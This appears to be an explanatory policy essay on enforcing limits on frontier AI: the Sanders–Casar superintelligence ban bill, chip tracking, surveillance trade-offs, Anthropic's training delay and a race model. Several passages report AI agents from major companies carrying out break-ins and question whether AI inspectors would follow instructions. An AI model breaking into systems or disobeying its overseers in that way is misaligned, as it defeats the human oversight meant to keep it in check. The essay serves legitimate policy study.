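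Biologists were more successful with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked researchers to suspend certain experiments, and they appear to have complied. The Asilomar conference replaced the moratorium with voluntary guidelines in 1975. Scher and colleagues note that these still prohibited especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The US National Institutes of Health then adopted rules for the research it funded and relaxed them when the feared accidents did not happen.

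The moratorium was short, few laboratories could do the work, and a public funder could withhold money from anyone who ignored the later rules. AI companies, by contrast, get their money from investors who want them to move quickly. The episode suggests that a brief pause can work when leading researchers support it, but it is weak evidence about whether a ban could last for decades.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

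A ban also needs to define what it forbids. The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 defines superintelligence by what a system can do. According to their summary, a system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. A system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also qualifies.

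The bill goes further by banning systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen reports in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill lists six such traits and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

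The sponsors compare the bill's 20-year maximum prison sentence to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

Schlangen objects mainly that the bill would outlaw AI that companies have already built. This is a fair criticism of the wording, since the sponsors themselves said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The word "possess" makes the problem worse. Some open-weight models can deceive people, so anyone who has downloaded one might be breaking the law. Prosecutors would probably ignore hobbyists, but enforcing the ban against everyone would mean inspecting home computers.

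A court would also struggle to decide whether a system "greatly" accelerates research. Even with unusual access to Anthropic, METR produced estimates ranging from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold. Anthropic has tried to define a threshold, but the company and its reviewers have not clearly agreed on when its models crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

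The sponsors argue that the companies have already shown they cannot control what they build. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, cites the break-ins by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It points out that all three companies had promised to pause or halt development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to keep those promises. Casar called cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck". The proposed agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so some existing models might be kept in modified form.

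Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical advances and a lower cost of living (ITIF, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

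In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. A narrower bill would avoid some of these problems, but it would still have to define recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, the September bill uses the term once and never defines it.

A ban on capabilities, unlike a limit on compute, covers every method of developing them. But scientists cannot yet measure many of these capabilities reliably, so it is still hard to offer such a ban as an answer to Yudkowsky's challenge to name one enforceable regulation.

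IFP suggests a more limited rule for automated research. Experts would set thresholds for particular activities, and a company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips into safety research or new applications. The thresholds would still be hard to set, but the rule would cover what a few companies do in their own data centres, not academic papers.

### Free speech and academic freedom

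A law against publishing a method restricts speech far more directly than a limit on chips does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a US appeals court held that computer code counts as speech because people can read and understand it, according to the American Enterprise Institute. But the court also upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

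In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not their weights. The government could probably require approval before a company released a model. A ban on publishing research would be harder to defend in court. Even for privately produced nuclear information, the Supreme Court has never decided whether the secrecy rules are constitutional.

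Academics also have a practical reason to object, because researchers find mistakes by reading and repeating each other's work, and a single training method can improve both safety and capability. For example, training language models on people's ratings of their answers made them better behaved and much more useful. A strict ban on better training methods might have stopped that work.

One reply is that a research ban is unnecessary because large experiments need a lot of compute, which governments can already control by tracking chips. Cotra's formula partly supports this. If chip controls cut the compute for experiments by a factor of 100, progress in methods would fall to a tenth of its original speed. If AI then made researchers ten times as productive, progress would recover to about a third of its original speed.

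But some breakthroughs need only small experiments. Training the biggest model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/500 of the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would begin monitoring. Developers needed far more compute to learn how well the design worked in very large models. Chip controls would therefore slow the testing and use of a new method more than its discovery.

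Another reason to avoid a general ban is that there are few frontier researchers, so officials could concentrate on a few companies. This argument is good while those companies have most of the expertise, but it will weaken as AI systems that can do research spread.

Norms and liability might also restrain researchers without censorship. Companies already keep many discoveries secret for commercial reasons. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's report removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If companies were liable for the harm their models caused, they might also release weights more cautiously. But a lawsuit cannot make a published method secret again, and the threat of one does little to deter people with few assets. These measures could slow the spread of dangerous knowledge, but they seem unlikely to contain it for decades.

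### How long could a regime stop at chips?

Running for a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's training run took about 4,700 times as much. If better methods cut the necessary compute by a factor of *a* each year, the time until such a cluster could train a model as capable as Astra in a year is:

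t = ln 4,700 ÷ ln a

Faster chips do not change the answer, because the limit counts H100-equivalents.

| Yearly gain from better methods (*a*) | What it could represent | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | A research ban that stops most progress | 46 |
| 1.7 | Progress at about half the historical rate | 16 |
| 3 | The historical trend | 8 |
| 9 | Progress at twice the historical rate | 4 |

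A regime that tracked chips but left research alone could therefore keep a given level of AI capability restricted for roughly four to eight years. It might last longer, because chip controls would also slow research, and many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Sixteen H100s also have too little memory to train today's largest models by current methods. But a sudden breakthrough could end the period early.

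How long the regime would remain useful also depends on which capability is dangerous. If disaster required a training run 100 times larger than Astra's, regulators would have about four more years, based on the historical trend. If Astra's abilities were already too dangerous to spread, regulators would have to protect the existing weights as well as limit training.

A halt lasting decades would need a research ban, but Plan A would not, because its declared projects keep improving and only have to stay ahead of secret ones. Scher and colleagues' proposed ban would work best while better methods still needed a data centre to be useful. If researchers discovered one that worked on ordinary computers, containing it would be much like containing PGP, the encryption software.

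## Would the monitoring be draconian?

The word "draconian" comes from Draco, a lawgiver of ancient Athens who, by tradition, punished even petty theft with death. It originally described harsh penalties, but people who call AI rules draconian usually mean that officials would watch too much, or that whoever ran the system would have too much power. A rule can be harsh in one of these ways and mild in the others, so it helps to look at five features separately:

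- how many people officials watch
- what they can see
- how severe the penalties are
- who controls the system, and who can overrule them
- whether a later government can undo it

An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 shows why one feature is not enough. Under the order, frontier developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models. Stanger (2026) reports in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that the National Security Agency chooses the models through a classified process, and that officials have shown the detailed rules to only a handful of companies. The scheme affects very few people and is nominally voluntary, but the public cannot check how officials use it.

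### Why chips are not like uranium

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that strict control of chips would be draconian. Its author, who writes as dsj, played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips.

The essay argues that slowing AI could itself do harm, depending on how governments do it, although people who favour a delay often present it as a harmless alternative to a large risk of catastrophe. Anyone who controlled the world's compute would have great power, because the controls would have to be severe and because compute is so important. A ruling party could, for example, supply its allies and refuse chips to a newspaper or an opposition campaign. The essay warns that leaders could use this power to make their rule permanent, especially while many democracies are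 weakening, and that a permanent tyranny could be worse than no future at all.

Supporters of chip controls often reply that governments already control uranium closely without becoming tyrannies, but uranium is easier to monitor without intruding on ordinary users. In large quantities it has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can watch the reactors and enrichment plants and ignore everyone who uses the electricity, since nobody can turn electricity into a bomb. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and the danger depends on how people use them. The essay's author spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the excessively risky uses while keeping the others private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

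Physics also makes uranium easier to regulate. Most reactor fuel contains 3 to 5 per cent of the isotope uranium-235 and weapons material about 90 per cent, and an inspector can measure the difference. Nothing about an H100 chip shows whether it is being used to design a medicine or a poison. Uranium is a little harder to regulate than the essay suggests, though. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to keep returning to enrichment plants.

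The essay's argument is strongest against rules about what people may do with AI and weaker against a limit on the size of training runs, because inspectors can check a run's size without knowing its purpose. For example, slowing the connections between groups of chips would obstruct a large training run without revealing anybody's data. Such a limit would also stop some harmless projects, so it is less precise than the author wanted, but it is much less intrusive than reading everything. The author accepts some export controls and rules that make chip sellers identify their customers, so the disagreement is partly about degree.

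### Howard's argument about concentrated power

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) responds to a proposal for safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier developers. He is more concerned about the companies that would hold the licences than about the inspectors.

Howard first claims that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than a manufacturer can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. A regulator who wanted such a guarantee would have to keep the model itself from the public and allow people only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The developer's staff would still have full access. If AI became extremely powerful, they would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government meant to regulate them. Criminals and rival states would try to steal the weights, and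 ambitious people would try to take over the companies. New competitors would need permission from a licensing board, which might become the most powerful group in the world. Howard doubts that anyone could easily reverse this, because the companies that benefited would defend it.

He also expected enforcement to reach people's homes, since volunteers could link their computers over the internet to train a model. He quotes Yonadav Shavit, who had proposed a system for checking AI chips, as writing that "exhaustively enforcing such rules" would mean policing personal computers. A less exhaustive rule that covers only frontier runs does not yet require monitoring home computers, because decentralised training is still far from frontier scale.

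Power over AI is already concentrated without licensing, since five companies own most of the world's AI compute. Licensing could make this worse by keeping newcomers out. For now, open-weight models limit these companies' advantage by giving anyone full access to a model only months behind the frontier. Howard's argument is therefore strongest against rules that would end the release of such models.

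Howard would rather regulate how people use AI. He suggests making users liable for harm, requiring disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and securing equipment such as DNA printers. He reasons that a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it, so developing one cannot be harmful. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a problem for this view, because OpenAI had not yet released one of the two models involved. Testing a model is a kind of use, but a law that covered only products and customers would not have applied to the attack.

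Howard also believed that society had plenty of time to learn before it acted. He cited a forecast that transformative AI had less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. That estimate looks far too low now that AI is speeding up AI research.

### The comparison with controlled medicines

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defended Plan A's chip rules in July 2026 against people who had called them Orwellian. He compared them with the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, and he thinks those rules do limited harm. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and companies keep developing similar medicines. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but most other people barely notice them. Alexander expects chip makers to be easier to regulate than drug makers because there are fewer chip makers and they are bigger.

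Alexander informally estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of strictness among American industries. His first estimate was from the 40th to the 75th percentile, a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's was from the 60th to the 97th. The rules would be strict under all three estimates. But a percentile measures only the burden on companies, and dsj and Howard are mainly worried about the power of the people in charge.

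The rules for controlled medicines do monitor ordinary people, because pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can search. A chip regime that copied these rules completely would record who used AI as well as who owned the chips.

Alexander admits two further drawbacks. The first would arise if factories made about twice as many phones and computers as they do now, which is unlikely before the mid-2030s. Governments might then have to tax consumer hardware or limit its sale until manufacturers redesigned it so that it could not train AI. Laptops could become more expensive, but nobody would need a licence for one.

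The second drawback is that after 2030 the United States and China would stop large companies from training new open-weight models. Officials would not search anyone's computer for old ones, so Alexander counts this as a loss of freedom but not as surveillance. He suggests the loss might be small, because a model that costs $10 billion to train may be too expensive to give away. Governments might ban powerful open-weight models anyway, since developers cannot add safeguards once people have downloaded them.

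Plan A would ban open-weight models, and it tries to replace what people would lose by making companies publish their algorithms. Any company with enough compute could then build a comparable model. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander is less optimistic, pointing out that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without requiring companies to publish their algorithms.

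He also argues that people already accept a lot of monitoring. Banks watch ordinary payments. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to tell the police about the killer's conversations with ChatGPT, and the company decided not to. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI use is private today. But existing surveillance is not a good reason to add more, and a government that can read everyone's conversations has more power than a company that can report one customer.

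### Could officials read what people ask an AI?

Chip tracking would be far more intrusive if inspectors could read the data as well as locate the hardware. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project, argues that Plan A would allow this by giving governments physical access to nearly all AI use in readable form, through taps on the optical cables in data centres. The AI Futures Project expects almost the whole economy to depend on AI, so the taps would carry business plans, engineering work and political strategy.

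Plan A does include "zero data retention" for consumers, which means that companies would not store people's conversations. The critic says that the plan sets these limits on the world's AI compute:

| Privacy guarantee | Most compute allowed (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention, presumably with some records kept | 100 million |
| No such guarantee | 100 billion |

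If every category were full, only about 0.1 per cent of the compute would have any guarantee of privacy. But that share would be 100 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the world's present stock, so a great many ordinary conversations could be mostly private. Companies, researchers and political parties that needed the most capable models would have much less protection.

The ban on open-weight models creates no surveillance itself, but it makes this problem worse by removing the main way to avoid surveillance. Today, someone who distrusts a monitored service can download a model and run it privately. Under Plan A, those private models would fall further and further behind.

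One of Plan A's writers replied that the plan "would still work OK" without the ban and with much more private compute. If he is right, two of the plan's largest restrictions on freedom are optional, and its supporters could answer much of the criticism by removing them. He also argued that governments could abuse AI more easily in a race, where there would be fewer leading companies and the public would know less about how they train their models.

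### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Bostrom, who proposed differential technological development, has also described a situation that might justify even universal surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would, by default, devastate the civilisation that discovered it. One of his examples is a world where anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries.

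He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use such a weapon and that no punishment would deter them. That would be more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. A government could not remove the ingredients, because everybody would already have them. It would have to catch people while they were preparing an attack.

Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI systems look for suspicious behaviour and alert human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. For today's population that would be about $1.2 trillion a year, though he expects savings from reduced crime to cover it.

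Such a system might take years to build, but warning of a new danger could come only hours or days ahead. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism". He also says that he deliberately left out most of the arguments against surveillance and gives no overall verdict. Some critics have missed this. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay against the proposal, described it as a complete recommendation, which its author later admitted was "a little sloppy".

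Bostrom's argument gives little support to universal surveillance for AI as it is now. He separates dangers that any individual could cause from dangers that come from the bad incentives of powerful states or organisations. His example of the second kind is a race to superintelligence, in which a leading developer may launch an unsafe system rather than lose to someone more reckless. Watching citizens would not solve that problem, and he thinks it could make conflict between states worse. He proposes stronger cooperation between governments. He also calls restricting materials "a great way" to reduce some threats, and for frontier AI those materials are chips.

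His argument would apply if an individual could train a dangerous model at home, or download and run one. Home computers are already becoming more capable. Stanger reports that laptops with a new Nvidia chip, on sale from autumn 2026, can run a model with 120 billion weights.

Earlier proposals for mass surveillance had similar problems. Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed suggestions that AI systems could analyse intercepted communications to find secret projects, or that a network of AIs could police all the others. They thought such surveillance was ethically problematic and that politicians were unlikely to support it because of AI risk alone. They also noted that the amount of surveillance needed depends on how easily developers can work in secret. They wrote that advanced research usually takes large investments, which less elaborate monitoring might detect. Frontier AI development has since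 required such investments.

### How the five levels score

The five features give quite different results for the levels of monitoring, from developers' reports to watching personal computers.

| Level | People watched | What officials see | Harshest likely penalty | Who is in control | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by developers | Staff at a few dozen companies | Safety tests and accidents | Large fines | Regulators and courts | Repeal the law |
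| Licences for large data centres | Operators and major customers | Owners, security and size of sites | Closure of a site | A licensing agency | Repeal the law, perhaps against the wishes of licence holders |
| Tracking of all AI chips | Chip makers and owners, or all AI users if inspectors read the data | Locations, and possibly the work itself | Prison for smugglers, or a shutdown | Probably the US and China | End the agreement and replace chips that have off switches |
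| Limits on research | Thousands of researchers, perhaps many more | Papers, jobs and private discussions | Prison | National agencies and an international office | Repeal the law, though lost discoveries and careers may not return |
| Watching personal computers | Billions | Potentially everything people do on them | Prison | Police and intelligence agencies | Remove monitoring software from billions of machines |

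Reports are not draconian on any of the five features, as long as courts and the public can check the regulators. Licences are not draconian either, although Howard's concern about the licensing agency's power applies to them.

Chip tracking can be mild or very intrusive. A register of owners, with inspections and rough location checks, is strict industrial regulation. Tracking becomes mass surveillance if inspectors can read the data that passes through the chips. The power to switch chips off should also score poorly for control, even if nobody reads the data, because a government could use it to cripple an economy.

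Limits on research affect far fewer people than a system for reading everyone's AI conversations, but they are draconian for the researchers they cover. Officials would have to find out what they were discussing, and a researcher could go to prison for publishing a method. Watching personal computers does badly on every feature. Togelius was right to object to it, but the other four levels do not require it.

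### Which safeguards work today?

**Privacy-preserving checks** let an operator prove what its machines are running without revealing users' data. Stanger cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which already does this for consumers. But Apple designed the hardware and is not trying to deceive its customers. Equipment that two rival governments could both trust is still at the prototype stage. So for now, such governments could count chips without reading anyone's data, but checking what the chips compute would risk leaks.

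Removing names from surveillance data is a poor way to protect privacy. The philosopher Mark Walker suggested that surveillance systems could automatically delete private details and keep only signs of danger. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this could not be done effectively, because researchers had repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data. They also described a proposal to use AIs as inspectors that could see every state secret but report only treaty violations. After the break-ins of 2026, governments would have good reason to doubt that such an inspector would follow its instructions.

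**Shared control** means that several independent parties must agree before anyone can use a dangerous power. In one version, which Bostrom calls "structured transparency", each official also sees only the information needed for a particular decision. Well-established cryptography lets engineers divide a digital key so that no single holder can use it.

The risk of abuse depends heavily on whether one key is enough or both are needed. Suppose each of two governments has an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting to abuse a power. If both must agree, the chance of abuse is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If either can act alone, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. Under Plan A, either the United States or China can halt the chips, which helps to stop violations but makes an abusive shutdown more likely. A system for reading private data should require both governments to agree.

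Even that protects people only if the keyholders are independent of one another. The US and Chinese governments might disagree about almost everything and still both want to read their citizens' conversations. A commenter on the critique of Plan A argued more broadly that for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar plan that leaves the power with the people carrying it out, and those people have strong reason to prefer it. Including courts, smaller countries and independent groups among the keyholders would help.

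An organisation can bypass an overseer that depends on it, as Facebook's experience shows. The company created an Oversight Board for decisions about content and eventually committed more than $200 million to it. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting the board.

**Expiry dates** force a government to justify its powers again. Stanger suggests three-year charters for small AI systems run by libraries and other local bodies. The systems would shut down unless the community renewed their charters. Such dates have a mixed record in surveillance law. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave investigators a temporary power to obtain business records. Congress renewed it several times while the National Security Agency secretly used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The power lapsed only in 2020, after newspapers had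 revealed the programme in 2013 and Congress had ended the bulk collection in 2015.

An expiry date also makes a limit on AI less effective, because a secret project can wait until the limit ends. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A would let a pause continue indefinitely if researchers had not learned to make advanced AI safe. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the register of chips for as long as necessary but let any power to read data expire after a year or two. The agreement would also need a plan for replacing off switches, since repealing a law does not remove them from the hardware.

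### Comparing tyranny with catastrophe

Monitoring is worth its danger if it prevents more harm than it causes. In a simple version, let *r* be the amount by which monitoring reduces the chance of human extinction, *t* the amount by which it raises the chance of permanent tyranny, and *v* how bad such a tyranny would be compared with extinction. Monitoring then passes the test if:

r > t × v

This ignores every other cost and benefit, but it shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose monitoring removes a third of the extinction risk and adds five percentage points to the risk of tyranny. If the original extinction risk is 60 per cent, *r* is 20 points, and the monitoring is justified only if tyranny is less than four times as bad as extinction. If the original risk is 3 per cent, *r* is one point, and the monitoring is justified only if tyranny is less than a fifth as bad as extinction.

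Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions. Someone who agrees should accept a lot of monitoring. dsj thinks the risk is real but that others are far too certain about it. dsj also believes a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction. Nobody can measure well how likely or how bad these outcomes are, so small differences in judgement can lead to opposite policies.

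Tyranny could also arise without monitoring, which critics of monitoring tend to leave out. A company or government that won an unregulated race to superintelligence might not need a chip register to dominate everyone else. In that case *t* could be negative, because an agreement that kept several countries and companies evenly matched would make tyranny less likely. Critics also rarely consider what frightened governments might do after a catastrophe. Bostrom suggests that if terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Careful monitoring that began before a catastrophe could prevent much harsher measures after one.

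Supporters tend to consider how inconvenient their rules would be but overlook how much power the rules would give to whoever enforces them. The If Anyone Builds It website admits that "something would be lost" under its limit on privately owned chips, but it describes the loss only as slower progress on a few people's projects. Alexander gives more attention to power. He worries that a government would adopt only the parts of Plan A that suit it, which is a serious objection to the plan he defends.

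Supporters also tend to judge a monitoring regime by its first version. As AI methods improve, a register of chips may no longer be enough after four to eight years. Officials would then have to let the old limits lapse, restrict research or start monitoring smaller computers. By then an enforcement agency would already exist, and its staff would probably not want it closed.

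## Does backing one path avoid the need for enforcement?

Backing a favoured path appeals to people who dislike monitoring, because a donor can fund one project without inspecting anybody else's. Supporters of AI safety have tried this for about 25 years. They helped start several leading AI companies, which then raced each other. The oldest safety organisation now wants a treaty, and the head of Anthropic wants new laws.

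### The record of the safety-first projects

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI, but soon made its main concern ensuring that AI would be friendly. The institute never produced an advanced system. It became MIRI in 2013 and worked mostly on mathematical theory. It probably had more effect on AI development through the people it brought together. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) reports that DeepMind's first investor was Peter Thiel, who donated to the institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the same movement, was another early investor.

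OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole. Two of its founders, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, had signed an open letter on AI safety a few months earlier. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing and help if another careful project came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do).

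Instead, people who left OpenAI started new competitors. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to pay more attention to safety. Musk started xAI in 2023 and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and each presented his company as a safer way to build AI. The safety movement's money, ideas or people helped create five AI companies between 2010, when DeepMind was founded, and 2024.

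Google, Meta and several Chinese companies had strong commercial reasons to develop AI with or without the movement, so Landau-Taylor, one of its critics, goes too far in blaming it for causing the race it feared. Nobody knows how many competitors there would be if the movement had never existed. But its leaders knew their campaign might speed up the research. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two of them about this in 2013, including MIRI's head at the time, and both thought it entirely plausible.

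In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic wants to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He denies that the company is trying to build a safe AI before others build an unsafe one. To encourage this copying, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. There is some evidence that this approach works. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied more capable models to stronger safeguards, and by May 2024 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar ones. But Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

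### MIRI's change of course

MIRI gave up more completely on backing a favoured path. In January 2024 it announced that it had turned to policy and public communication and wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI (2026) states that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". On this view, no current project is worth backing to build it first, however careful its staff are.

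In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (April 2026) argued that slowing or stopping any one company would achieve almost nothing. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it would have used. Yudkowsky therefore wants to restrict the chips, as MIRI's draft agreement would. He argues that the rule would have to apply everywhere, because data centres in Iceland alone could be enough to build a superintelligence.

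This is almost the reverse of his earlier position. In 2008 he preferred a local strategy, which one capable group could carry out, and thought a unanimous one was impossible. He now wants something close to unanimity, partly because he has become much more pessimistic about making AI safe. The shift to expensive, specialised chips has also made such a rule more practical than it looked in 2001.

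Yudkowsky acknowledges that such a law would need to be backed by force. If North Korea built a secret data centre with stolen chips and diplomacy failed, he would have other countries destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk.

He also rejects the claim that a ban requires a worldwide tyranny. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring nuclear weapons. Governments slowed their spread far more than pessimists expected, and ordinary people never had to obey the International Atomic Energy Agency in their daily lives. This is a good answer to the charge of tyranny, but it supports his hope of a complete ban less well, because nine countries have nuclear weapons and he thinks a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

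### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has tested how much one careful company can do alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to give itself time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

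*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial". He explains that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead.

However, the delay may barely postpone the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's forecast that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop the research that makes later models better. Lifland thinks the forecast is slightly too low, but even a week would be short compared with the six-week delay.

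Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put these waits into the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are limited because a company can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slower progress might provide an extra year or two.

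All these forecasts come from one group's model, so they could share a mistake. But they fit *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of the companies, which describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Critics disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85 when he should stop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more concerned about who sets the pace of AI development. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

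### Why more teams can mean more danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show why careful people may take risks in a race. Shulman was a research fellow at MIRI when he worked on it, so MIRI had a warning based on a formal model about extra competitors two years before OpenAI began.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

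A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and that victory is now riskier, so it loses ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss:

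se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The chance of a disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as *en*. With µ set to 1, the results are:

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Adding a team usually makes disaster more likely, even if the new team is no more reckless than the others. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and they are less likely to win if they have more rivals.

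More information can also be harmful, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. If every team knows everyone's capability, the chance of disaster with enmity at 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.67 for two teams, and from 0.8 to 0.83 for five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which skimping on safety gives little advantage. The last is a kind of selective support. However, the model assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe if it goes slowly enough. The table shows no risk for a single team only because of this assumption, which MIRI rejects for present methods. The model also ends when a team builds the first AI, so it doesn't cover what happens if another team later builds an unsafe one.

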